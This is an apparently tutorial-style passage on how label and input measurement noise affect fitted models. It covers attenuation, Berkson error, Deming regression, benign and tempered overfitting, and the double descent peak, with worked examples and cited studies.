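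Random noise can also affect fairness, though less predictably. Flipping 30% of labels at random nearly doubled an SVM's equalized-odds gap between colleges with and without many veterans, from 0.065 to 0.124. On hospital readmission data, the same noise slightly reduced the disparity between groups.

The problem affected every type of model tested. FT Transformer lost a third less AUC under biased noise than XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, and its best AUC was higher on 10 of 13 datasets. But its accuracy varied more with the settings, with a standard deviation of 6.2% compared with 2.0% for XGBoost. Jackson and colleagues suggest that FT Transformer's attention mechanism, which changes the weight of each feature from case to case, may reduce the influence of corrupted features, but they did not test this.

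One fairness-oriented method, FairEG, lost at most 3.6% of its AUC, but its initial AUC was about 24% below CatBoost's. Another, FairRS, lost 4.6%, and its equalized-odds disparity more than tripled.

More complicated patterns of label errors were even harder to detect. Errors that affected only people who belonged to two groups at once hardly changed accuracy on the unemployment data, but they made some fairness gaps several times larger. Fairness constraints helped only if they covered the attribute linked to the errors. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend checking a sample of labels from each sensitive subgroup by hand.

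## Predicting what noisy inputs do to the fitted function

With enough data, a model trained with squared loss recovers the target function despite label errors that average zero. Input errors that average zero still distort the fitted function, however large the training set, because the labels recorded at one input come from examples with different true inputs.

Suppose patients' usual blood pressures follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 130 and standard deviation 15, and a single reading has an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation 10. A reading of 160 could come from someone whose usual pressure is 165 and who had a low reading, or from someone whose usual pressure is 150 and who had a high one. The second case is about four times as likely, because usual pressures near 150 are much more common. Among patients with a reading of 160, the average usual pressure is 151.

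A model trained on these readings with squared loss learns the average label at each reading. If w is the recorded input and x the true one,

g(w) = average of f(x) over all examples recorded at w

More patients make this average more precise, but it remains different from f(w).

The formula requires the reading error to be unrelated to the outcome once the true input is known, which isn't always the case. *Does Timing Matter?* (Sherlock, Boon and colleagues, 2026) describes a blood test for a herpes virus that made fewer mistakes in patients with cervical cancer than in those without it. The results below do not apply to such systematic errors.

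### The attenuation factor for a line

Let y = βx + ε, where the true inputs x have variance σ²range. The recorded input is w = x + δ, where δ has mean zero and variance σ²x and is independent of x and ε. The least-squares slope is the covariance of w and y divided by the variance of w. The errors δ and ε add nothing to the covariance, which is βσ²range, but δ raises the variance of w to σ²range + σ²x. With unlimited data, therefore,

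fitted slope = β · σ²range / (σ²range + σ²x) = β / (1 + (σx/σrange)²)

The number multiplying β is the attenuation factor. Ting (2024) calculates it in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* for several signal-to-noise ratios σrange/σx. It is 0.99 at a ratio of 10, 0.90 at 3 and 0.50 at 1. In the blood pressure example, the ratio is 1.5 and the factor is 0.69.

The formula includes neither the number of examples nor the label noise. Ting's simulations had perfect labels and evenly spread inputs, yet the model still predicted high values too low and low values too high. Astronomers often blame this pattern on inaccurate labels or a shortage of extreme examples.

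Attenuation depends on the spread of the inputs as much as on the quality of the instrument. If the usual blood pressures of people in a study had a standard deviation of 5 instead of 15, the same cuff would give an attenuation factor of 0.2.

Averaging repeated measurements of the same input reduces the shrinkage, because their errors partly cancel. Averaging k independent readings divides σ²x by k, so at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, four readings raise the shrinkage factor from 0.50 to 0.80. Adding unrelated inputs has no such effect, because each coefficient shrinks by its own factor.

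Correlated inputs offer similar protection. Ting simulated the prediction of a star's iron content from its brightness at many wavelengths. When the noise was 10% of the normal brightness, the factor was 0.63 with the 10 most informative wavelengths and 0.85 with 100. With 1% noise and 100 wavelengths, the factor was 0.998, but it fell to 0.81 when the stars' temperatures also varied by up to 2,000 kelvin in either direction. Temperature affects each wavelength differently, so the inputs no longer moved together.

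Noise in one input can also distort the coefficients of others. Suppose an outcome equals x₁ and does not depend on x₂. Both inputs have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. If x₂ is exact but x₁ has noise of variance 1, least squares with unlimited data gives

prediction = 0.39w₁ + 0.37x₂

The model uses x₂ as extra evidence about the true x₁, and anyone reading the coefficients would think both inputs mattered about equally. If x₁ were missing, the coefficient of x₂ would be 0.6. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this extreme case in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*. When the outcome is the sum of the input's effect and an omitted variable's effect, a model trained without that variable learns the input's effect plus the omitted variable's average effect at each input. Their example is a network that predicts alcohol misuse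 from brain scans and gives a higher probability to any brain that looks male. Adding a noisy measurement of the omitted variable removes only part of this distortion.

### Curves lose their fine detail

In the sine example, suppose the recorded positions have Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ = 0.1, a tenth of the way around the circle. The true positions are spread evenly, so an example recorded at w is equally likely to come from either side, and its true position is w − δ. The model learns the average of

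sin(2π(w − δ)) = sin(2πw)cos(2πδ) − cos(2πw)sin(2πδ)

The second term averages zero because δ is symmetric. The average of cos(2πδ) for a Gaussian error is exp(−2π²σ²), so

g(w) = exp(−2π²σ²) · sin(2πw)

At σ = 0.1 the multiplier is exp(−2π² · 0.01), or 0.82. The model learns a wave with the right shape and position, but its amplitude is 18% too small.

For a wave that repeats k times around the circle, the exponent is k² times as large. A wave with two cycles keeps 45% of its amplitude, one with three keeps 17%, and one with five keeps less than 1%. If the target combines a broad wave with fine ripples, noisy inputs can erase the ripples from the fit while hardly changing the broad wave. No amount of extra data will restore the ripples.

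The formula for a line would wrongly give a factor of 0.89 here instead of 0.82, because positions spread evenly from 0 to 1 have a standard deviation of 0.29. The gap grows if the data cover more waves of the same length, because σrange increases while the loss of amplitude stays the same. The loss for a wave is small only if the noise is small compared with the wavelength.

Input noise also makes the labels look noisier than they are. Examples recorded at the same position have different true heights, which adds 0.16 on average to the label variance of 0.09. An estimate of label variance from the scatter around the fitted curve would be nearly three times the true value.

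In a similar case, Sherlock and colleagues fitted the amplitude of 3cos(4x) to 50 points whose inputs had an error variance of 0.05. The same calculation predicts an amplitude of about 2.0. Their fit gave 1.78, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.49, while fitting with the true inputs gave 2.97.

### Neural networks are attenuated too

Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, tested whether a neural network avoids the problem. The target was y = 2x, and the 1,000 training inputs were drawn evenly from −5 to 5, with Gaussian noise added to them. The network had two hidden layers of 64 units and more than 4,000 adjustable parameters. Since a network has no single slope, Ting plotted its predictions for 200 noisy test inputs against the true outputs and measured the slope of that relation.

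The slope was about 0.9 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 3, 0.5 at a ratio of 1, and 0.1 at a ratio of 0.3. Both the network and linear regression followed the curve 1/(1 + (σx/σrange)²). This formula describes the best straight line, and it is exact for a flexible model only when the true inputs and the errors are both Gaussian. Ting's inputs were not Gaussian, but this evidently made little difference.

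Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made no difference at any strength tested. It can stop a network from fitting individual errors, but attenuation would remain even if the network fitted none of them. Averaging many such networks would not remove the attenuation either.

Some astronomers add fresh noise to the inputs at each pass through the data. Ting argues that this leaves the attenuation unchanged, but for a line it makes the attenuation worse, because the recorded inputs already contain noise. When the signal-to-noise ratio is 1, adding the same amount of noise again lowers the attenuation factor from 0.50 to 0.33.

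In the tests, noisy inputs flattened the fit more when the target was curved. For y = x³ at a signal-to-noise ratio of 2, a larger network had a slope of about 0.65, compared with the 0.80 expected for a straight line.

### When attenuated predictions are the right ones

Whether attenuation needs correcting depends on what the model is for. If new inputs will have the same kind and amount of noise as the training inputs, the attenuated model will predict better than a corrected one. A patient whose measured level is 160 probably has a usual level nearer 151, and the attenuation already accounts for this difference.

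The table shows both situations for the sine example, assuming unlimited training data. The error is the mean squared difference between the prediction and the target at the true input.

| Curve used for prediction | New inputs without noise | New inputs with the same noise |
|---|---|---|
| True sine | 0 | 0.179 |
| Learned wave, amplitude 0.82 | 0.016 | 0.163 |

When inputs are noisy, the true function predicts worse than a function fitted to noisy inputs. For lines, *Prediction in polynomial errors-in-variables models* (2020) notes that ordinary least squares predicts consistently from noisy inputs when all the variables are Gaussian. *MEBoost* (2017), which introduces a method for selecting variables measured with error, cites the statistician Buonaccorsi's argument against correcting for the error on these grounds. In its simulations, however, correction reduced the prediction error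 even for noisy inputs. This doesn't contradict Buonaccorsi's argument, which concerns simple regression with large samples. The correction may have helped the method choose the right variables from limited data.

Problems arise when the noise level differs between training and use. Suppose researchers train a model on averages of six blood pressure readings and a clinic then uses it with single readings. The attenuation factor is 0.93 for the averages and 0.69 for single readings, so the model's slope is about a third too steep for the clinic. *Measurement error and precision medicine* (2019) considers the opposite case, in which studies use a cheap, noisy measurement to develop treatment rules that doctors later apply to accurate measurements. The slope would then be too shallow.

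The attenuated slope also mispredicts the effect of changing the true input. If risk rises linearly with usual blood pressure and the relation is causal, a drug that lowers everyone's usual level by 10 points reduces risk by 10 times the true slope. A model with an attenuation factor of 0.69 would predict only 69% of that reduction.

### Estimating the true inputs

For a straight line with one input variable, the simplest correction is to divide the fitted slope by the attenuation factor. Calculating that factor requires σ²x, which repeated readings can provide, as they do for label noise. Subtracting σ²x from the variance of the recorded inputs then gives σ²range.

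Deming regression instead estimates the true inputs together with the slope. For a line through the origin, it chooses β and every xᵢ to minimize

Σ (yᵢ − βxᵢ)²/σ²y + Σ (wᵢ − xᵢ)²/σ²x

where σ²y is the variance of the label errors. The first sum is small if the estimated inputs explain the labels, and the second if they stay close to the recorded inputs. With r = σ²y/σ²x, the best estimate of each true input is

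xᵢ = (r · wᵢ + β² · yᵢ/β) / (r + β²)

This estimate is a weighted average of the recorded input, wᵢ, and the input that the label implies, yᵢ/β, with more weight on whichever is more precise.

Deming regression depends heavily on r. Suppose the true slope is 1, and the inputs, their errors and the label errors all have variance 1. Ordinary least squares gives a slope of 0.50 with unlimited data, and Deming regression gives 1.00 if r is correct. Assuming half the true σy raises the Deming slope to 1.65, and assuming twice the true σy lowers it to 0.61. The label error variance must also include any real variation around the line, such as differences between patients with the same blood pressure. Leaving this out makes the fitted line too steep.

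Ting's LatentNN method extends the idea to neural networks by replacing βxᵢ in the formula with the network's output at xᵢ. Each estimated input starts at its recorded value, and gradient descent then adjusts these estimates and the network's weights together.

Weight decay is essential here, although it did not help on its own. Otherwise, a network flexible enough to interpolate the noisy data could reduce both sums to zero without moving any inputs, which would leave the noise uncorrected. Penalizing large weights favours a smoother function, which fits the labels only if the inputs move.

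In the y = 2x test, LatentNN brought the average slope close to 1 at every signal-to-noise ratio from 1 to 10. It also recovered the shape of x³ at a ratio of 2. Ting chose the weight decay that gave the highest slope on validation data, which favours the method because the slope was also the measure of success. This probably had little effect, since varying the weight decay a thousandfold at a ratio of 2 moved the slope only between 0.94 and 0.98.

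LatentNN was less reliable when it had only a few correlated inputs and the noise was heavy. With three inputs and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, its slope was about 0.7, compared with 0.2 for an ordinary network. With ten or more inputs, the slope was about 0.9 at the same ratio and close to 1 at ratios of 2 and above. In simulated star spectra with 10% noise, the slope was 0.5 with three wavelengths and at least 0.95 with ten or thirty. Ting recommends the method for ratios above about 2, with 10 to 100 informative inputs and 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The method estimates every input of every example, so 50,000 examples with 100 inputs add 5 million numbers to fit.

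The user must supply both noise levels. Underestimating σx leaves some attenuation, and overestimating it can make the fitted function too steep.

Correcting the function does not remove the noise from new inputs. In the y = 2x test at a ratio of 1, the true function applied to noisy inputs has a mean squared error of 33.3, the same as predicting the mean for every example, while the attenuated line has an error of 16.7. The corrected predictions are right on average for examples with a given true output, which helps in a search for rare stars with very low metal content. But they have twice the variance of the true outputs, and the attenuated predictions have half, so neither set can be used directly to describe how metal content is distributed among stars.

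Ting suggests reversing the model when the labels are more precise than the inputs. The reversed model is trained to predict the spectrum from the star's properties, and one then searches for the properties that best explain a new spectrum. The noisy measurements are now outputs, where errors that average zero do not bias the fit.

### Berkson error

So far the recorded value has varied around the true one. With Berkson error, named after the statistician Joseph Berkson, the true value varies around the recorded one:

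x = w + u

where u averages zero and is independent of w. This often happens when someone sets the recorded value in advance. A laboratory schedules a measurement for noon, for example, but a technician takes it a few minutes early or late.

Group averages can have the same effect. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* describes a study of radon, a radioactive gas, in which people without individual measurements were assigned the average for their area. If the area averages are exact and individual exposure varies by the same amount within each area, the result is pure Berkson error. The individual measurements had ordinary reading errors, so one column of a dataset can contain both kinds of error.

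Berkson error does not bias a fitted straight line. The average of β(w + u) at a recorded value w is βw, because u averages zero there. Unlike the extreme blood pressure readings, extreme recorded values here are not likely to be exaggerated. In simulations by Sherlock and colleagues, with 1,000 datasets for each kind of error, estimated slopes centred on the true value under Berkson error but were consistently too low under ordinary reading error. The extra scatter still makes each estimate less precise, and *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* notes that both kinds of error make a real effect harder to detect.

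Curves are biased under Berkson error as well. For small errors, the average of f(w + u) is approximately

f(w) + ½σ²u · f″(w)

where σ²u is the variance of u and f″ measures how sharply the curve bends. The second term lowers peaks and raises troughs. In the sine example, the amplitude again shrinks to 0.82 at σu = 0.1, exactly as it does with ordinary reading errors. The two kinds of error have the same effect there because the inputs are spread evenly around a circle, so there are no extremes.

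In three tests with Berkson error, Sherlock and colleagues estimated the amplitude of 3cos(4x) at 2.08, 2.03 and 1.86, close to the calculated value of 2.0. The lowest estimate came from scheduling every measurement at a peak or trough. Any timing error then moves the measurement away from the extreme, so the errors cannot cancel.

Timing errors matter less for smooth growth, provided there are enough measurements. For a parasite population growing exponentially at a rate of 0.531 per day, timing errors with a standard deviation of a quarter of a day raise the average curve by only 0.9%. Yet when Sherlock and colleagues fitted one simulated series of 13 measurements, they overestimated the initial number of parasites by a factor of 2.4. The largest, latest counts dominated the fit, and a small error in the growth rate produced a large error in the initial number when extrapolated back 24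 days. Repeated measurements would reduce this error, which comes mainly from variance, but would not restore the amplitude of the cosine.

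## Estimating how much random noise reaches the fitted function

Noise in the inputs biases the fitted function, but independent label errors that average zero mostly add variance. For many learners, a short calculation gives the size of that variance, because each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels:

g(x) = s₁(x)y₁ + s₂(x)y₂ + … + sₙ(x)yₙ

The weight sᵢ(x) is how much the prediction at x rises when label yᵢ rises by 1. *Treatment Effect Estimators as Weighted Outcomes* (2024) lists least squares, ridge regression, splines, kernel methods, regression trees, random forests and boosted trees among the learners that predict this way.

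### The sum of squared weights

With yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ, the noise adds s₁ε₁ + … + sₙεₙ to the prediction. Squaring this sum produces products such as s₁s₂ε₁ε₂, which average zero because the errors are independent. Only the squares remain, so

variance of g(x) = σ² · (s₁(x)² + … + sₙ(x)²)

The plain average of two labels has half the noise variance of a single label. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the average has 82% of that variance. Weights can also amplify noise. A line through two points, extended past the second by the distance between them, predicts 2y₂ − y₁, which has five times the noise variance of a single label.

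The formula assumes independent errors, so it does not cover an offset shared by all the labels. It also assumes that the weights do not depend on the labels, so it is not exact for trees. When a tree is fitted by choosing the split with the largest difference in labels, that choice depends partly on chance, so the tree's predictions can vary more than the formula implies.

Averaging the k nearest neighbours gives each of their labels a weight of 1/k. The squared weights add up to 1/k, so the variance is σ²/k.

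For least squares with p parameters, the variance of the fitted values at the n training inputs averages pσ²/n. The n errors form a vector whose squared length averages nσ². Fitting keeps only the part of that vector that the p parameters can reproduce. The squared length of that part averages pσ², and dividing by n gives the average variance per input. The variance can differ between inputs. For a straight line fitted to many evenly spaced points, it is σ²/n in the middle and about 4σ²/n at the ends.

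In the sine example, σ² is 0.09 and n is 100, so each parameter adds 0.0009 to the clean error. Fitting a constant and a sine and cosine of one cycle takes three parameters and gives a clean error of 0.0027, with no bias. Adding waves of two, three, four and five cycles, which the target does not contain, raises the count to 11 and the error to 0.0099. With 100 parameters, the fit interpolates the training data, and its clean error at the training inputs is 0.09, equal to σ².

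Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, use the same sum to compare different kinds of models. They define a model's effective number of parameters as n times the average sum of squared weights. This equals p for ordinary least squares and n/k for nearest neighbours, so as much noise reaches the fitted function when averaging 20 neighbours on the circle as when fitting five parameters.

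### How many neighbours to average

A larger k lowers the variance but flattens the wave, because the neighbours being averaged lie at different heights on it. Averaging k evenly spaced points multiplies the amplitude by sin(πk/100) / (k · sin(π/100)). The table gives the result averaged over the whole circle, including a small error because the neighbours are rarely centred exactly on x.

| k | Amplitude | Bias | Variance | Clean error |
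|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.0002 | 0.0900 | 0.090 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.0003 | 0.0090 | 0.009 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.0022 | 0.0045 | 0.007 |
| 30 | 0.86 | 0.0101 | 0.0030 | 0.013 |

Going from 1 neighbour to 10 removes nine tenths of the error and adds almost no bias. Going from 20 to 30 reduces variance by 0.0015 but increases bias by 0.0079. The best choice is k = 18, with a clean error of 0.0065, and any k from 14 to 21 gives an error within 10% of that. Someone choosing k from noisy held-out labels can therefore miss the optimum by a few neighbours with only a small increase in error.

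The best k depends only weakly on the noise. Doubling the noise's standard deviation to 0.6 quadruples the variance but raises the best k only from 18 to 24, because the bias grows roughly with the fourth power of k. Even with the best k, the nearest-neighbour mean has more than twice the error of the three-parameter fit, whose form happens to match the target.

In the classification version, the k neighbours vote. Away from the class boundaries, a single neighbour gives the wrong class whenever its label is wrong, which happens 20% of the time at η = 0.2. A vote of three is wrong 10.4% of the time, a vote of five 5.8%, and a vote of eleven 1.2%.

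### Models that fit every label

At a training input, an interpolating model gives the input's own label a weight of 1 and every other label a weight of 0. Curth and colleagues point out that the weights at new inputs can still be spread over many labels, and that interpolating models differ in these weights.

Joining neighbouring labels with straight lines predicts each point from the labels on either side, with weights 1 − t and t, where t is the fraction of the distance from the first input to the second. The sum of the squared weights averages 2/3 between two inputs, so the average variance in the sine example is 0.06. Doubling the number of examples brings the neighbours closer together, but each prediction still depends on only two labels, so the error stays near 0.06.

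Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, sort learning methods by what happens as the training set grows without limit:

- Overfitting is benign if the error on fresh labels falls to the lowest possible value, so that the noise does no lasting damage.
- It is tempered if the error settles above that value but stays finite, or, in classification, stays better than guessing.
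- It is catastrophic if a squared error grows without limit, or a classifier ends up no better than guessing.

Straight-line interpolation is tempered. Passing a single polynomial through all the points is catastrophic, because the curve swings ever more wildly between them.

One family of classifiers shows all three behaviours. In *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators*, Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025) studied a vote that weights each training label by 1/distance^β. The weight becomes infinite at distance zero, so the classifier always reproduces its training labels. They proved that if β exceeds the number of input dimensions, overfitting is tempered, with a clean error at most roughly proportional to the noise rate. If β equals the number of dimensions, an older theorem shows that overfitting is benign. If β is smaller, the clean error for some target functions stays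 above a fixed level however little noise there is. Barzilai and colleagues call this catastrophic even when the classifier beats guessing, a broader definition than Mallinar and colleagues use.

The difference comes from the weights. Suppose that inputs have one dimension and that the i-th nearest example is i times as far away as the nearest. At β = 2, the nearest label has about 61% of the total weight, however large the dataset. If the same weights were used to average numerical labels, about 40% of the noise variance would reach the prediction. At β = 1, the nearest label's share is 10% with 10,000 examples and 7% with a million. The share keeps falling as the dataset grows, but so slowly that "benign" describes the infinite-data limit better than it describes most datasets. When β is below 1, distant examples outweigh nearby ones, and a small class surrounded by a larger one can be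 outvoted even within its own region.

### Storing a wrong label without using it

A model can fit a wrong label and still predict well nearby if it deviates from the target only in a very narrow region. *Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) describes such a function as a signal plus spikes. In the sine example, one could add a spike to the three-parameter wave at each training input, just tall enough to reach the label and a hundredth as wide as the gap between inputs. The function would then fit all 100 labels, but the spikes would add less than 0.001 to the wave's clean error of 0.0027.

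Haas and colleagues built this behaviour into neural networks by adding tiny, fast oscillations to the activation function, which determines each unit's output. The oscillations fitted the noise and left the smooth part of the learned function almost unchanged. On small, low-dimensional datasets, these networks generalized well even when trained until they overfitted.

A model with many inputs can fit noise without visible spikes. Suppose each example has a few strong features that determine the target and D weak, unrelated ones. A linear model can fit the noise in example i by using that example's combination of weak features. A new example has a different, nearly perpendicular combination, so the stored error hardly affects its prediction. When D is much larger than n, the noise variance that reaches new predictions is about σ²n/D, or 1% of σ² with 100 examples and 10,000 weak features.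 *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) summarizes similar conditions from earlier work, in which a few important directions contain most of the target and the many remaining directions have similar variances.

### Nikolaou's comparison of five learners

Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, tested five learners on a task simple enough to allow exact calculation. Each input consists of a number Z from 0 to 7 and 16 random binary digits unrelated to the label. The true class is 1 if Z is 4 or more. The recorded label is wrong with probability 0.2 when Z is even and 0.1 when Z is odd, so even a perfect classifier has a 15% error rate on fresh labels. Excess risk is a learner's error rate on fresh labels minus this 15%.

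All five learners trained on 4,096 examples and fitted almost every label. Their training error was 0.001, which a few pairs of examples with identical inputs but different labels would explain. With 2¹⁹ possible inputs, about 16 pairs of examples should share an input, and about four of those pairs should have different labels.

| Learner | Training error | Excess risk | V (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
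| Memorize-and-smooth | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| Random forest | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.001 | 0.064 | 0.406 |
| 1-nearest neighbour | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.642 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.001 | 0.131 | 0.660 |

Nikolaou constructed a learner called memorize-and-smooth to make the point. It keeps a table of all training examples and returns the stored label if a new input matches one exactly. Otherwise it takes a vote among the roughly 500 training examples with the same Z. Fewer than 1% of new inputs match a stored one, so the wrong labels in the table hardly ever matter. Nikolaou built in the fact that only Z is relevant, so nobody could use the learner where that is unknown. The random forest performs nearly as well without this information by averaging many trees.

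Nikolaou proves that every exact interpolator stores the same amount of information about the label noise (roughly 2,437 bits in this task), so the amount of noise a model has memorized cannot explain these differences. The measure V, which he calls expressed information, instead measures how much predictions on new inputs vary when a learner is retrained many times on fresh samples. V is the entropy of the learner's predictions at one input across those samples, averaged over inputs. It is 0 if every sample leads to the same prediction and 1 bit if the prediction is as unpredictable as a coin toss.

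V ranks the learners correctly because, with two classes, it determines how often a retrained model departs from its own most common prediction. If the most common prediction is right, then

excess risk = average of (1 − 2 × noise rate) × (probability of departing from it)

With unlimited data, the nearest neighbour's probability of departing equals the noise rate, so its excess risk is half of 0.6 × 0.2 plus half of 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.10. The measured 0.125 is higher, probably because the irrelevant digits sometimes make an example from the other class the nearest one.

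Nikolaou repeated the test with eight learners, three sample sizes and five noise levels. Across the 120 combinations, the rank correlation between V and excess risk was 0.96, compared with 0.14 for training error. More data did not always reduce excess risk. For a neural network trained to interpolate, it rose from 0.051 with 256 examples to 0.075 with 4,096.

### Choosing a model by how little its predictions vary

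Comparing the two models' predictions requires no labels, so V can also be used to choose between models. Nikolaou's min-V rule is to train each candidate on two separate halves of the data and pick the one whose two copies agree most often on unlabelled inputs. The halves must not overlap, because models trained on the same wrong label make the same mistake. In five-fold cross-validation, each wrong label is in the training data of four of the five models.

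The main test used 15 real datasets with three kinds of added label noise and six flexible candidates. The table shows regret, which is how much the clean error exceeds that of the best candidate. It also shows computing time relative to a single fit with a held-out validation set.

| Selection method | Symmetric noise | Class-dependent | Feature-dependent | All | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
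| Held-out validation | 0.0083 | 0.0218 | 0.0107 | 0.0136 | 1.00 |
| 2-fold cross-validation | 0.0068 | 0.0173 | 0.0053 | 0.0098 | 1.24 |
| 5-fold cross-validation | 0.0036 | 0.0100 | 0.0033 | 0.0056 | 4.99 |
| Min-V | 0.0022 | 0.0121 | 0.0021 | 0.0055 | 1.25 |
| Consensus criterion | 0.0023 | 0.0057 | 0.0019 | 0.0033 | 2.39 |

Every method does far better than a random choice, which would have a regret of 0.085. Min-V matches five-fold cross-validation with a quarter of the computation.

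The min-V rule can fail because V measures variance and ignores bias. A model too rigid to fit the target gives nearly the same predictions whatever the sample, so min-V will select it. In the sine example, a similar rule based on variance would choose 30 neighbours over 20, and the constant model over both. Nikolaou found that the regression version works only when the candidates have similar bias. For classification, his remedy is the consensus criterion in the table, which takes a vote among many candidates and penalizes those that often disagree with the result.

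The other failure comes from unequal flip rates, which shift the decision boundary in the same way for every flexible model, so the copies agree with one another but are wrong. Nikolaou recommends estimating the flip rates by comparing the consensus with the recorded labels, and switching to noise-corrected cross-validation if the rates are clearly unequal. The test among flexible candidates gives this advice little support. Under class-dependent noise, corrected five-fold cross-validation had a regret of 0.0105, slightly higher than that of the uncorrected version and nearly twice that of the consensus criterion.

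### Small ReLU networks

Neural networks are harder to analyse, and exact results exist mainly for small ones. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so the graph of a network with one input and one layer of these units is made of straight segments. In *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023) studied such networks when they fit every noisy label with the smallest possible weights. Training often favours small weights, although the link between the two is not well understood for regression.

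How much the noise affects the fitted curve depends on how the error is measured. As data are added, the curve's error levels off at a multiple of the noise under absolute loss (tempered overfitting) but grows without limit under squared loss (catastrophic overfitting).

Spikes cause the difference. To keep the weights small, the network bends the curve as rarely as possible, so it sometimes extends two steep pieces until they meet instead of joining neighbouring labels directly. A steep piece arises when two training inputs lie very close together but have different labels. A tall spike needs a wide gap between inputs with a very narrow gap on each side, and its height is roughly the ratio of the wide gap to the larger of the narrow ones. With randomly placed inputs, the chance that both neighbouring gaps are at least H times narrower than the wide one falls as 1/H², so the average height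 is finite but the average squared height is infinite.

Joshi and colleagues proved that spikes can at most double in height when the inputs are evenly spaced, so overfitting is then tempered under squared loss too. Tests on a regular grid, including the sine example, can therefore make an interpolating network look safer than it would be on randomly collected data.

In classification, only the sign of a spike matters, not its height. Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, studied two-layer networks trained on data whose true class is always positive, with a share of the labels flipped. With one input dimension, overfitting is tempered. If training reaches a local optimum of the problem it implicitly solves, the error on clean data is proportional to the noise rate. Without that assumption, they could only show that the error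 is at least a constant times the fifth power of the noise rate and at most a constant times its square root.

Overfitting becomes benign when the data has many more dimensions than examples. Random inputs in high dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another, so the network can fit a wrong label at one input with little effect elsewhere. Its constant terms make it predict the majority class for all new inputs. The argument depends on these terms, because a network with only two units and no constant terms misclassifies at least half of all inputs once it has fitted a single negative label.

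The proof requires the number of dimensions to exceed roughly the square of the number of examples, or 250,000 dimensions for 500 examples. Experiments showed a gradual shift toward benign overfitting at much lower dimensions. The shift occurred at lower dimensions when the noise rate was low, and near 50% noise the clean error remained well above zero even in the highest dimensions tested. Changing the width from 50 to 3,000 units made almost no difference. A constant target is a special case, though, and Kornowski and colleagues say it is unclear how to extend their high-dimensional proof to varying targets.

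Larger networks trained on real images appear tempered. Mallinar and colleagues trained a deep network to tell animals from vehicles with some labels flipped. When the network fitted all the labels, its error rose with the noise rate and levelled off above zero as the training set grew. With early stopping, networks behaved benignly.

Small weights may not be necessary for this. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, considered a network chosen at random from all those of a given size that fit the labels. If a much smaller network can represent the target, the random one still generalizes. When some labels are corrupted, they bound its error by roughly the network's width times the fraction corrupted. For a network 100 units wide with 5% of labels wrong, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing, so it is informative only when label errors are rare or the network is narrow.

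### Why smoothness does not prevent the damage

In a fixed number of dimensions, a smooth interpolating function is less safe than a spiky one. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) proved in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* that the excess error of a smooth function that fits noisy labels does not fall to zero, however many examples there are. They measure smoothness by the size of the function's derivatives, and the result covers every interpolating function for which this size is within a constant factor of the smallest possible.

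The proof adds up the error around individual training points. A fixed fraction of the n training labels are badly wrong and belong to inputs that are not too close to any other. A function with limited derivatives that fits such a label cannot return to the target immediately, so it stays wrong over a region of volume about 1/n. More data makes each region smaller but creates proportionally more of them, so their total volume does not change.

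This agrees with the result on spikes. The guaranteed minimum error shrinks as the permitted factor grows, because a rougher function can return to the target sooner. Haas and colleagues had proved a similar result for a narrower class of smoothness measures. Their result also covers models that fit only part of the noise, as long as the training error is below σ² by a fixed proportion.

The theorem of Karhadkar and colleagues assumes that examples are spread fairly evenly over a bounded region, and it applies to only some smoothness measures. It does not establish how large the remaining error is. Mallinar and colleagues found that for kernel regression with the Laplace kernel, a common smooth method, the excess error is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions. The lasting damage that interpolation can do in theory may therefore be very small in a problem with hundreds of inputs.

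### The double descent peak

Making a model larger does not always increase the noise that reaches its predictions. The error often peaks sharply when the number of parameters is close to the number of examples, then falls as the model grows further. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes this pattern, known as double descent, largely to variance.

Linear regression shows how the peak arises. With more parameters than examples, many sets of coefficients fit the labels exactly, and the usual choice is the set with the smallest sum of squares. If the features are independent Gaussian variables of equal variance, the noise part of the clean error at new inputs averages

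- σ² · p / (n − p − 1) when p is below n − 1
- σ² · n / (p − n − 1) when p is above n + 1

For 100 examples, this gives the following multiples of the noise variance.

| Parameters | 10 | 50 | 90 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise variance passed on | 0.11σ² | 1.0σ² | 10σ² | 11σ² | 1.0σ² | 0.11σ² |

From 99 to 101 parameters, the average is infinite. When there are nearly as many parameters as examples, some combination of the features hardly varies in the training set. The model can fit the noise along that combination only with huge coefficients, which cause huge errors on new inputs, where the combination varies normally. The variance at the training inputs doesn't reveal this problem, since it is only 0.9σ² with 90 parameters. With many more parameters than examples, the model can spread the same noise over many small coefficients.

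Every entry in the table is a multiple of σ², so doubling the noise variance doubles this part of the error at every size, and the increase is greatest where the multiplier is largest. Neural networks behave similarly. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which a higher share of wrong labels raised the peak. A peak can also appear with perfect labels, because any part of the target that the model cannot represent acts much like noise.

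Past the peak, a model can have low variance and still be poor. With 1,000 equally strong features and 100 examples, the variance is small, but the fit recovers on average only a tenth of each true coefficient. Overfitting is benign only if the features that matter are much stronger than the rest.

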